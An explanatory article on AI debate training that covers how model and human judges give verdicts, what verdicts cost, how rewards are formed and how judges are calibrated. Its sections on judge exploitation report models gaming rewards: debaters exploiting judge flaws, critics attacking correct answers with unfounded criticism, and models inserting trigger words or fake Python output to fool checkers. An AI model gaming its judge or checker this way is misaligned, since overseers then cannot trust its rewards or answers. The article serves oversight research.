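# Judging debates at training scale: model judges, sampled human verdicts and mixtures of the two

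## What is debate training, and what does the judge do in it?

Debate training is a method of training AI models in which two models argue about a question before a judge and earn a reward for winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to supervise models on work that people cannot check. People can teach some tasks by demonstration, such as labelling images. They cannot perform other tasks but can still grade them. For example, most people could not steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it did one. On a third kind of task, a person can neither produce a good answer nor recognise one, because the flaw in a bad answer is too subtle. The researchers suggested that a second model should look for the flaw, and that the person should only decide which model won the argument. OpenAI's web announcement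 of the paper (2018) compares this to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

In its original form the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
5. The reward is zero-sum: what one debater gains the other loses, so each does best by raising its own chance of winning.

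Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The Alaska debater then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion may flip with each statement, so the debate should continue until neither side can say anything that would change it. The debaters also stay on one line of argument instead of listing every merit of every destination, and a debater who abandons Alaska halfway and proposes Hawaii has in effect conceded. This keeps the transcript short enough for a judge who could not survey all the considerations.

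### How a verdict changes a model

Debate training uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the judge gives each one a score. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the higher-scoring responses more probable, without showing the model a correct response. Suppose four responses score 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The average is 0.5, so the simplest version of the algorithm makes the first two more probable and the last two less probable, weighting each change by the score's distance from the average (0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5).

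Irving and colleagues borrowed self-play from game programs such as AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself. The model argues both sides of the debate, so its opponent is always as strong as it is, even as it improves. The rules of Go determine the winner without error, but in a debate a person has to decide who won, or a model in that person's place. The 2018 paper already proposed training a model to predict human verdicts.

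In most training experiments of 2026, one debater, the proposer, gives an answer, and the other, the critic, argues against it. Experiments use this format because when both debaters must offer an answer, strong models often offer the same one and have little left to dispute. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses the proposer-critic format on programming contests and abstract puzzles. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, uses it on competition maths and prints some of the debates in full.

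One of their problems asks for every x that makes log₂ x, 1 + log₄ x and log₈ 4x consecutive terms of a geometric sequence, where each term is the previous one times a fixed ratio. The proposer writes y for log₂ x, so the three terms are y, 1 + y/2 and (2 + y)/3. In a geometric sequence the square of the middle term equals the product of the outer two, so y² − 4y − 12 = 0. This gives y = 6 or −2, and x = 64 or 1/4. The proposer checks both values (64 gives 6, 4, 8/3, with ratio 2/3) and submits them.

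The critic sees the problem and the written solution, but not the private reasoning behind it. It objects that the proposer stated the squaring condition only for a nonzero first term but then applied it to every y, and so never showed that 64 and 1/4 are the *only* solutions. The judge, a smaller model, works through this plausible objection and finds no gap. The first term is zero only when x = 1, which would make the sequence 0, 1, 2/3, and no ratio can produce that. The quadratic has exactly two roots. The judge therefore votes for the proposer.

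Kenton and colleagues ask the judge for eight such votes on each debate. The proposer's reward, r, is its share of the votes, and the critic's is 1 − r. If all eight votes go to the proposer, the rewards are 1 and 0. If two go to the critic because of its objection, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25, and the critic is rewarded for attacking a correct answer. The rewards always sum to one, but subtracting half a point from each would make the game zero-sum without changing what either debater should do. One model plays both roles, so both rewards update the same weights. Training makes solutions like this one more probable when the model is the proposer, and bluffs like this one less probable when it is the critic. The judge stays frozen throughout training.

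Critics also find real errors. In another of the printed debates, the proposer minimises an expression by plugging in the end point of a range, and the critic points out that no permitted values of the variables reach that end point. The judge checks the claim, agrees, and rejects the answer. A judge that saw only the solution might well have missed the error, since each line of algebra before that step is sound.

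### The claim about lies, and its dependence on the judge

The method rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They hope that, if this is true, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at the game's equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its own strategy. They also hope that self-play will find such an equilibrium. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that there is no guarantee of this.

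An idealised case shows why the claim might be true. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers lie below 2²⁰, which is about a million. The judge cannot count them. One debater states a total, along with the count for each half of the range. If the total is false, at least one of the half-counts must be false too, and the opponent points it out. The debater must then split that half in the same way, and the opponent again picks the false part. After twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. A debater who gave a false total is eventually left defending a false claim that the judge can check, while one who gave the true total can answer correctly at every step.

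Irving and colleagues prove that a judge limited to quick, polynomial-time checks can settle any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. A judge that only checks single answers can settle only problems in NP, a class that most theorists believe to be much smaller. Nobody expects real models to solve all of PSPACE, but the theorem suggests that a judge may be able to supervise work it could not do or check alone.

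"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small test on images of handwritten digits, with an image classifier as judge. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater each committed to a digit in advance and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the games. This is weak support for debates in words, because the liar could choose misleading pixels but could not falsify them.

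In the prime-counting game, the judge's last check decides the result, so the false total wins if the judge gets that one number wrong. Real debates are more vulnerable because a person may misjudge any step. Irving and colleagues worry that people will side with whatever they already believed, and that some disputes will depend on concepts the judge does not have. Their theory implies a threshold of judging ability above which the judge no longer limits the method, and they leave open whether people are above it. Below it, the incentive reverses because debaters are rewarded for what the judge accepts. If a false claim wins more often than its refutation, training makes false claims more common, and self-play makes debaters increasingly skilled at arguing for them.

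*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that proposes an answer in each round and sees only the verdict on the debate, never the true answer. For any number d above 1, the paper constructs problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes if the judge never errs. If the judge errs in k rounds, every learner makes a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to d times k. Errors do much less harm in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the supposed right answer after each guess, and k corrupted answers cause about k mistakes plus a smaller term. The paper's problems were built to produce the worst case, so the result does not predict how many mistakes an average training run will make. It does show that a judge who is wrong 1% of the time will not necessarily yield a model that is wrong about 1% of the time.

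### Two kinds of accuracy

The debate can be dropped after training. Irving and colleagues note that in use the game can stop after step 2, once the answers have been given, and Kenton's team likewise keeps only the proposer's first response. The critic is there to make the reward more accurate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton liken the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues the case whatever the facts. They think even a critic that lies is doing its job, as long as the proposer's answers end up correct.

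Experimenters therefore distinguish two measures. Judge accuracy is how often the verdict agrees with the known correct answer, or ground truth. Proposer accuracy is how often the proposer's first answer is correct, which is what matters to a user who sees only that answer. A more accurate judge should produce a more accurate proposer, but one measure can improve without the other.

If 75 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 75% accurate but useless for training, because every answer gets the same reward. A harsh judge that rejects all 25 wrong answers and 45 of the right ones is only 55% accurate, but a model can learn from its verdicts. With a reward of 1 for each accepted answer, right answers get 0.4 on average and wrong ones get 0. For this reason Kenton and colleagues track the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes into account all four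 combinations of right or wrong answer and acceptance or rejection. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for verdicts that carry no information. The harsh judge scores about 0.38, and the one that accepts everything scores 0 by convention. Neither accuracy nor the coefficient measures the quality of the reasoning. The judge in these experiments rules only on the final answer, so a proposer that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning counts as correct.

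Older experiments did not measure proposer accuracy because the debaters did not choose their answers. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers and assigned each debater a side, which was the wrong one half the time. They could only measure whether the judge picked the right side.

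Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge unopposed, to test whether the opponent contributes anything. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes consultancy as the stand-in for ordinary training on human feedback, where a person rates an answer without hearing the case against it. Michael's consultant has an even chance of having to defend the wrong answer, whereas in the proposer and critic format, the proposer picks its own answer and argues for it without a critic. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) let the judge question the consultant between statements.

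The upper baseline is training on known answers, where a program gives the proposer a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not, without a judge. A developer who had known answers for every task would train on them directly, so the interesting uses of debate are on tasks without them, such as open-ended research or summarising a very long document. Experimenters nevertheless work mostly on maths and code. They hide the known answers from the debaters and the judge, then use them to measure how far debate closes the gap between consultancy and training on known answers.

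Judge exploitation occurs when debaters raise their reward by taking advantage of the judge's mistakes rather than by giving better answers or arguments. Carro and colleagues call it judge hacking, and Kenton and colleagues call it reward hacking. When the correct answers are known, it shows up as reward that keeps rising while the verdicts become less accurate.

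## Why can people not judge every training debate, and how does judging for training differ from judging in use?

A training run uses up verdicts far faster than people can give them. In a small experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), with a setup close to that of Kenton and colleagues, one mid-sized open model plays both proposer and critic on competition maths problems, and a smaller model judges. Each training step includes eight separate debates on each of 64 problems, or 512 debates, so 100 steps use 51,200 verdicts.

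Suppose people gave those verdicts and spent ten minutes on each, which is about how long a debate takes to judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged three-round debates about COVID-19 in sessions that averaged about 11 minutes. In the longer of Wells's two formats, the judge reads four passages of up to 768 tokens each (tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write). That is up to roughly 2,300 words, or ten minutes of reading at an ordinary pace.

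At this rate, 51,200 verdicts take about 8,500 hours, or nearly five years for one person working full time. Wells's team estimated that the computing for the debaters cost about $250, while judges paid the US federal minimum wage would cost about $62,000. Researchers also rarely do only one run. Comparing four versions of the game, with three runs of each, takes about $3,000 of computing, which a team can easily spend overnight, and more than 100,000 hours of judging.

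Even a developer who could pay for all the human verdicts would have to wait for them. The training algorithm needs the verdicts on one step's debates before it can change the weights, and the next step's debates come from the changed model. Each step requires 85 hours of judging. If 85 people work at the same time, a step takes an hour and the whole run takes two and a half working weeks. The alternative is to collect verdicts beforehand on an earlier model's debates. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues call human labels "expensive and often offline".

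Maths debates are also short, whereas Kenton and colleagues note in their blog post that an AI agent's single attempt at a long task can reach millions of tokens. They call fast human verdicts on such attempts "hopelessly impractical". One million tokens is about 750,000 words, so a single verdict would take more than fifty hours of reading.

Debate ought to help here, because the critic can direct the judge to one disputed step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how much the judge then has to read in *Debate is efficient with your time*. In one example, a computation has a million elementary steps, each of which combines two earlier bits into a new one. One debater writes down the result of every step, and the other points to a single step whose result does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the pointer, which takes 20 bits because 2²⁰ is about a million, and three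 more bits for the disputed result and its two inputs. In general, the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits for a computation of s steps, so doubling the number of steps adds one bit.

The proof assumes that debaters never miss an error and that the task breaks down into steps with fixed rules, which few research questions do. Even if practice matched the theory, each verdict would take less time, but the number of verdicts would stay the same. Wells's run would still need 850 hours of judging at one minute per debate.

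### A model that predicts the human verdict

Irving and colleagues expected this shortage in 2018. They proposed training a model on a limited number of human verdicts and letting it judge most debates instead of people. The plan saves time only if the model learns from few examples. They argue that it can, since judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. In the geometric-sequence problem, for example, the judge only had to check one objection. The judge can therefore be less capable than the debaters. To test the model judge, the developer shows it and a person the same debates and counts how often they agree.

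The idea came from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The team wanted to teach simulated robots and game-playing programs from human feedback, but such programs practise for hundreds or thousands of hours, and nobody can grade all of that. So they trained a second network, now usually called a reward model, to predict what people would prefer.

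A person watches two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The reward model gives the clips scores, R₁ and R₂, and estimates the chance that the person picks the first clip as e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂). If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if the first clip scores one point higher, it is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the choices people made. Meanwhile, the robot learns from the predicted scores and supplies new clips for people to compare.

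People needed three to five seconds per comparison, and they judged less than 1% of what the programs did. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. One of them learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour. For a typical Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimate that human labels cost about $36 at the minimum wage and computing cost $25.

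If people likewise judged one in a hundred of the debates in Wells's run, they would judge 512 debates in 85 hours, for about $620, which many research teams could afford. But in an hour a person can judge only six debates, or compare 900 pairs of clips, so the reward model gets far fewer examples to learn from for the same amount of human time. Debate therefore depends much more than the robot experiments did on the assumption that judging is easy to learn.

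That assumption is more plausible now than it was in 2018, because language models can read an argument before anyone trains them to judge. Kenton's frozen judge is an off-the-shelf model. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael fine-tuned a judge on human verdicts from two earlier studies, then used it to train the debaters. This is close to what the 2018 paper proposed.

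Christiano and colleagues also found that people cannot give all their verdicts at the start of training. When the team collected comparisons only then, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the programs later behaved in ways that no early clip had shown. In the video game Pong, one program learned to avoid losing points but not to try to score, so it played endless identical volleys. A judge of debates can go out of date in the same way. If it agrees with people on 95% of the debates from step 1, that is weak evidence of how well it will judge at step 100, after the debaters have learned from thousands of verdicts. Developers therefore need some fresh human verdicts during training, which an audit sample provides.

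A developer can train a model by self-play in a simulated world that has little to do with human goals, without any human verdicts. Such training may be unsafe, but it is fast. Irving and colleagues also worried that debate might struggle to compete with it, even after a reward model had cut the number of human verdicts debate needs.

### One person judging one debate

Debate can also help a person make a decision directly. One of the questions in the 2018 paper is "Should we interview Eve?", which the debaters answer from a CV and links to past work. A manager could read that one debate and decide. Most experiments with human judges are closer to this use than to training, because the debaters in them do not learn from the verdicts.

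Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people to find 68 judges with suitable beliefs about COVID-19, half of them mainstream and half sceptical. Their judges were right 63.2% of the time before a debate and 70.1% after it. In consultancy, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Carro and colleagues had each participant judge a single debate about an unfamiliar technology, and capped each turn at 100 words to hold their attention. They chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

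Both studies found that debate helped people, but neither collected nearly as many human verdicts as training needs. Carro's team ran five experiments with people and analysed 507 verdicts, while Wells's debaters use 512 in a single training step. Carro's team also collected more than 75,000 verdicts from model judges.

The manager can take as long as the decision allows. Rahman's judges could question either debater, and a manager could also ask a colleague to read the transcript. Carro and colleagues found that people's high-confidence verdicts were more reliable, so a manager who remains unsure has a reason to look for more evidence. Few of these options are available when the next training step cannot start until 512 verdicts are in.

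The manager also needs only a yes or no from a verdict, while a training algorithm needs to know how attempts at the same problem differ. If a judge accepts all eight solutions, the algorithm learns nothing from the group, even if some were much more convincing than others. Finer scores avoid this. Kenton's experiments use the share of votes, and Arnesen's team uses the judge's stated confidence. The team tried two rewards based on the logarithm of that confidence, and the resulting debaters won 71% and 67% of their debates against debaters that had learned only which of two speeches was better. Using the confidence directly did slightly better.

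The effect of a single mistake differs even more. If the manager's verdict is wrong, a good candidate loses the interview, and no later verdict makes up for it. A wrong verdict in training is one of 51,200 and moves the weights only slightly in the wrong direction, and later verdicts can move them back.

A trained model in use can benefit from the same averaging, provided that each of its mistakes does little harm. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) give a bound on the total loss over T decisions. With a perfect training signal, this loss grows no faster than ρk√T, where ρ is the largest loss any single decision can cause and k is the delay before the developer retrains the model. The average loss per decision therefore shrinks as T grows.

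Their example is an AI research agent in a sealed data centre. It works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. One bad paper does limited harm. Where a single mistake could be a disaster, good average performance would not be enough, because the developer would need every important answer to be right. The scheme also adds to the shortage of verdicts, because the developer has to keep training the model for as long as it is in use.

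Finally, the manager's debaters do not change in response to the verdict. If the manager favors confident prose, a debater may happen to benefit from it once. In training, debaters learn to exploit a weakness that the judge shows often enough.

### Random errors and learnable errors

Whether wrong verdicts average out depends on what causes them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its chance of occurring depends only on whether the answer is right. They call it systematic if it depends on something else in the question or answer, such as a particular word. Debaters can't learn to cause random errors, but they can learn to cause systematic ones if they can control the trigger.

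If a judge errs at random 20% of the time, a right answer earns an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2. A proposer that is right 70% of the time then earns 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and one that is right 60% of the time earns 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. The better proposer still earns more, so training favours it.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, gives the general rule. Let p be the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and n the share of right answers that it rejects. A proposer with accuracy a then earns an average reward of p + (1 − p − n) × a. The constant term p makes no difference to training, because the algorithm only compares answers with one another. The factor 1 − p − n, known as Youden's J, determines how much the reward rises with accuracy. It is 0.6 for this judge, so ten extra points of accuracy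 bring six extra points of reward.

Random errors therefore weaken the signal without changing its direction. The number of verdicts needed to tell two proposers apart grows roughly with 1/J², so this judge must give nearly three times as many as a perfect one.

By this arithmetic, a poor adviser on a single decision could still be a useful judge for training. Rahman's judges were wrong after 30% of debates. If those errors were random and equally common in both directions, J would be 0.4, and the two proposers would still earn different rewards, 0.58 and 0.54. But the manager might find a 30% chance of a wrong decision unacceptable.

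Training experiments mostly support the rule. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that a model learns at a speed proportional to J, learns nothing at J = 0, and gets worse when J is negative. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model learned from unit tests (automatic checks that run its programs) while the experimenters added false acceptances and false rejections. The model's best score was 0.892 when both rates were 5% and 0.851 when both were 40%. At 50% each, where a verdict no longer depends on whether the program works, it was 0.781. These are mostly single runs, so small differences mean little.

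Gupta and Joshi also report a case from Lv and colleagues, who reversed the reward on 40% of their maths questions. Their model's score on a standard test still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, against 75.85% with correct rewards. But in the same work, a different model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong, although J was still 0.4. Training can usually tolerate random errors, but the formula does not guarantee this for every model.

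Now suppose the proposer that is right 60% of the time finds a style, perhaps a tone of complete certainty, that makes the judge accept half of its wrong answers instead of a fifth. It earns 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68, more than the 0.62 of the plain proposer that is right 70% of the time, so training now favours the worse proposer. With this style, even a proposer that is right 40% of the time would match the plain proposer's 0.62.

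A proposer could earn even more by combining the style with better answers. But the style has lowered J from 0.6 to 0.3, so each further point of accuracy earns half as much as before. If the judge came to accept every answer in that style, J would be zero and the proposer would earn nothing extra for being more accurate.

Egashira and colleagues produced such effects on purpose. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker that was correct except for one planted flaw. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to begin with that word, its arithmetic stopped improving, and it finished at 64.3% correct, against 85.6% with a flawless checker. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write what looked like a Python program, followed by an invented output.

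Whether a trigger stalled progress or destroyed it depended mostly on how often the model used the phrase before training and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average.

The initial error rate did not reliably predict the damage. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, and accuracy levelled off too early. When the researchers made the checker accept near misses on one side only, either too high or too low, it made fewer errors at the start but the outcome was worse. They suspect that the one-sided flaw taught the model to overestimate or underestimate systematically. A developer who measured accuracy before training would have chosen the more harmful checker. The 2018 proposal to compare the model's verdicts with a person's on the same debates has the same problem, because the agreement rate measures how often the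 two differ but not whether a debater can learn to make them differ.

In these experiments, systematic errors in the other direction, where the checker rejects correct answers, did much less harm. When one checker rejected every correct answer written in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese. A lone proposer can learn to avoid whatever makes the judge reject good answers. In a debate, though, the critic gains from every rejection, so it has an incentive to trigger these errors.

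Suppose the critic finds a tone that makes the judge from the earlier example reject half of right answers instead of a fifth. Against the proposer that is right 70% of the time, the critic's average reward rises from 0.38 to 0.59, and J again falls to 0.3. The critics in Wells's run did learn to attack correct solutions with harsh, unfounded criticism.

Kenton and colleagues expect human judges to face the same problem as model judges once models are slightly better than people at a task, because people will then make mistakes that a model can learn to cause. They suspect that strong optimisation will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it. Human judges reached the 70.1% and 57.6% with debaters that had never learned from those judges' verdicts. The same people might do much worse against debaters that had learned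 over 51,200 debates what convinces them.

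## How is a model judge built and calibrated to human verdicts?

A developer can build a model judge by prompting an existing model, fine-tuning a model on debates that people have judged, or training one on questions with known answers. The developer then has to convert the judge's output into a reward and, if that reward is a probability, check how often the judge is right when it gives each probability.

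### Prompting, fine-tuning and known answers

Prompting an existing model is the easiest way to build a judge. Kenton and colleagues prompt Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and need no human verdicts, but a prompted judge keeps the biases it already had. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that the order of the debaters and the length of their arguments swayed model judges. They had the judge read every debate in both orders so that neither side gained from its position, and they limited each debater to 150 words per argument.

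Many prompted judges also work from a rubric, a written list of what to look for. *Rulers* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways such judges depart from human graders. Their scores shift with the wording of the prompt, they cite no evidence that a person could audit, and their scales don't match the boundaries people draw between grades. The paper's method locks the rubric and ties each score to evidence. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* presents a system that learns to combine the outputs of several judges with different rubrics to match human preferences, without needing to change the judges.

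Fine-tuning adjusts the judge's weights so that it predicts the verdicts people gave. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael used 1,611 transcripts that people had judged for two earlier studies. At ten minutes each, judging those transcripts would take about 270 hours, compared with 8,500 hours for people to give every verdict in a training run like that of Wells and colleagues.

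Newer work on fine-tuning uses far more examples than people could judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced human graders with a large model, gpt-oss-120b, which gave each answer to a general request a score from 0 to 9. This produced about 164,000 training examples. Models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters agreed with gpt-oss-120b much more closely after fine-tuning on these scores than they did with only a prompt.

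Known answers give a judge a firmer training target. In their 2018 digit game, Irving and colleagues trained the classifier on labelled images with most of the pixels hidden, then kept it fixed while the debaters chose which pixels to reveal. A judge of arguments can likewise learn by reading a debate and predicting which answer is correct.

### Turning a verdict into a reward

The simplest reward gives 1 to the debater the judge prefers and 0 to the other. A debater therefore gets the same reward for barely persuading the judge as for fully convincing it.

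A developer can keep the margin by asking the judge to write down a probability, such as 85%, or by reading the probability from the model's computation. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. If the judge must answer "A" or "B", the probabilities of those two tokens show how strongly it leans toward one answer.

The two readings can differ widely. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares them on 490 pairs of answers. When the token probability for the first answer was above 80%, it averaged 98%, but that answer won only 61% of the time. When the stated probability was above 80%, it averaged 88%, and the answer won 76% of the time. Across five ranges of probability, the average gap between the probability and the win rate was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for stated ones. The paper's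 explanation is that a token probability reflects the model's confidence once it has committed to an answer format, while a request for a number forces it to consider its uncertainty.

A developer can also use the model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes token probabilities. The difference between the logits of "A" and "B" equals the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of "A" when only those two tokens count. The table shows a debater's reward when the judge gives their side a probability of 60%, 90% or 99%.

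| Form of reward | 60% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Logarithm of the probability | −0.51 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Log-odds (difference of logits) | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

If the reward is the judge's probability, raising it from 50% to 90% adds 0.40 and raising it from 90% to 99% adds 0.09. If the reward is the log-odds, the same steps add 2.2 and 2.4. A debater can therefore gain more from making a convinced judge surer than from winning over an undecided one, and an overconfident judge gives very large rewards. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability, going from 10% to 20% adds 0.69 and going from 80% to 90% adds only 0.12, so training concentrates on debates that the debater is losing badly.

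Judges that give grades also lose information if the reward is only the most likely grade. Liu and colleagues use the expected score instead. If the judge assigns a 60% probability to a grade of 7 and 40% to an 8, the reward is 7.4, and a slightly better answer can raise it to 7.5 without changing the most likely grade.

### What calibration means

A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its verdicts are correct. Of the debates in which it gives the winner a 90% probability, the winner should deserve to win in 90%. The developer has to choose the standard for who deserved to win. If the standard is known answers, 90% means that the side is right nine times in ten, and if it is human verdicts, 90% means that people would choose that side nine times in ten.

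A judge can be well calibrated without being accurate, or the reverse. Suppose the first debater is right in half of all debates. A judge that always gives it a 50% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated, but its verdicts don't help identify the right side. Another judge might pick the right side every time but never give it more than a 60% chance, which makes it perfectly accurate and badly calibrated.

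A judge's agreement with people is a separate measure from its accuracy, because people make mistakes. Arnesen's team estimates that about 10% of the human verdicts it used may be wrong, so a judge that reproduced all of them would repeat those errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) divides agreement into two rates, which a developer estimates from a set of answers labelled by both people and the judge. Sensitivity is the share of human-accepted answers that the judge also accepts, and specificity is the share of human-rejected answers that the judge also rejects. If human verdicts are treated as the truth, the sum of the two rates minus one is Youden's J, the factor that determines how much signal a reward carries.

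Model judges are usually overconfident, according to *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025). The paper proposes estimating a judge's confidence with linear probes, which are small classifiers applied to the model's internal activations. It also suggests giving less weight in training to verdicts the judge is unsure about.

### A worked correction

Suppose a judge gives one side a 90% probability in each of 100 debates, and people judging the same debates agree with it in 70. The judge's odds were 9 to 1, and the odds that people agree are 7 to 3. The natural logarithms of these odds are 2.20 and 0.85, and 0.85 divided by 2.20 is about 0.39. To calibrate the judge, the developer multiplies the log-odds of every verdict by 0.39 and converts the result back into a probability.

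A verdict of 90% then becomes 70%, 99% becomes about 85%, 60% becomes 54% and 50% stays at 50%. This method is called temperature scaling because multiplying the log-odds by 0.39 is the same as dividing them by a "temperature" of 2.6. It cannot make a judge more accurate, because a side above 50% stays above 50% and the winner of the debate never changes. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove more generally, in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, that any strictly increasing correction preserves the ranking of the judge's scores.

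Temperature scaling does change the size of the reward. If the reward is the probability, the winner's lead over the loser in the 90% debates shrinks from 0.8 to 0.4. If the reward is the log-odds, every reward shrinks by the same factor. Some training algorithms, including the one Liu and colleagues use, divide the rewards for each group of answers by their spread, which cancels that factor. With such an algorithm, a developer who trains on log-odds gains nothing from temperature scaling.

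When the judge gives probabilities, the correction can change which behaviour training favours, because a reward is often an average over several debates. Say a cautious opening speech always leads to a verdict of 75%, while a bold one leads to 99% half the time and 40% the other half. Before the correction, the average reward is 0.75 for the cautious speech and 0.695 for the bold one. Afterwards the averages are about 0.60 and 0.66, so training favours the bold one.

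The factor of 0.39 comes from a single group of verdicts. If people already agreed with the judge's 60% verdicts 60% of the time, applying the factor would make those verdicts miscalibrated, so a developer should fit it to debates from the judge's full range of confidence. The estimate from the single group is also imprecise. With 100 debates, an observed agreement of 70% is compatible with a true rate of about 61% to 79%, which corresponds to factors from 0.20 to 0.60. Judging even those 100 debates would take a person about 17 hours.

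### A judge tuned on human verdicts

Arnesen, Rein and Michael ran the most complete test of a judge calibrated to human verdicts. Each question is about a short story of more than 10,000 tokens and has a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only the passages they quote. Each debater gives an opening speech without seeing its opponent's, then a second speech after reading both openings.

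The first judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which had two faults. Its probabilities were overconfident, and it tended to agree with whoever was speaking. Before any consultant had been trained to persuade it, it sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultants defended the right answer in exactly half of the cases.

The team therefore fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts, each labelled with a person's verdict and their confidence in it, from 50% to 100%. For some consultancies, they paired the opening speech with a verdict the person gave only after the third speech. Later verdicts are more accurate, so they accepted a possible loss of calibration. The training taught the judge to write its confidence as a number, but the probabilities it assigned to the tokens of the debaters' names were better calibrated. Those probabilities had clustered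 near 0% and 100% before fine-tuning but no longer did afterwards. On the 490 answer pairs, by contrast, written numbers were more reliable, so a developer has to check both measures for each judge.

The debaters were copies of a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B. The researchers trained them first on existing transcripts and then with direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. To make the pairs, the researchers had a debater write two versions of a speech, continued the debate from each, and averaged the judge's confidence at the end of each branch. Each of two rounds of training added 7,512 pairs.

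Ordinary DPO uses only which speech was better and treats that preference as certain. Arnesen's team also used the size of the difference, converting the two average confidences, C₀ and C₁, into a target probability for preferring the first speech. The target is σ(7 × (C₀ − C₁)), where σ converts log-odds into a probability. Confidences of 0.8 and 0.7 give a target of 67%, and 0.9 and 0.1 give more than 99%.

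After one round of training, debaters trained on the logarithm of the confidence won 41% of their debates against those trained on the plain confidence, and debaters trained on the log-odds won 42%. The team had scaled all three rewards so that the preferred speeches received the same total weight. All three beat ordinary DPO, so keeping the margin mattered more than its exact form. The comparison measured only how often the debaters won, not whether any of the rewards led the judge to more correct verdicts.

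The researchers tested the debaters on 433 new questions. Training raised their win rate against other versions of themselves from 31% to 67%. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when two copies of the fully trained debater argued than when two copies of the starting model did. This gain in accuracy is the important result because the researchers had rewarded the debaters only for winning and had never shown the judge their transcripts.

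Consultants also became more persuasive, and the judge sided with them 50% of the time instead of 36%. Its accuracy showed no clear trend. Averaged over all stages of training, accuracy was 77% for debate and depended on the form of consultancy:

| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, who may be defending either answer | 68% |
| Two consultants separately, with the verdicts averaged | 72% |
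| Two consultants side by side, neither having seen the other's speeches | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

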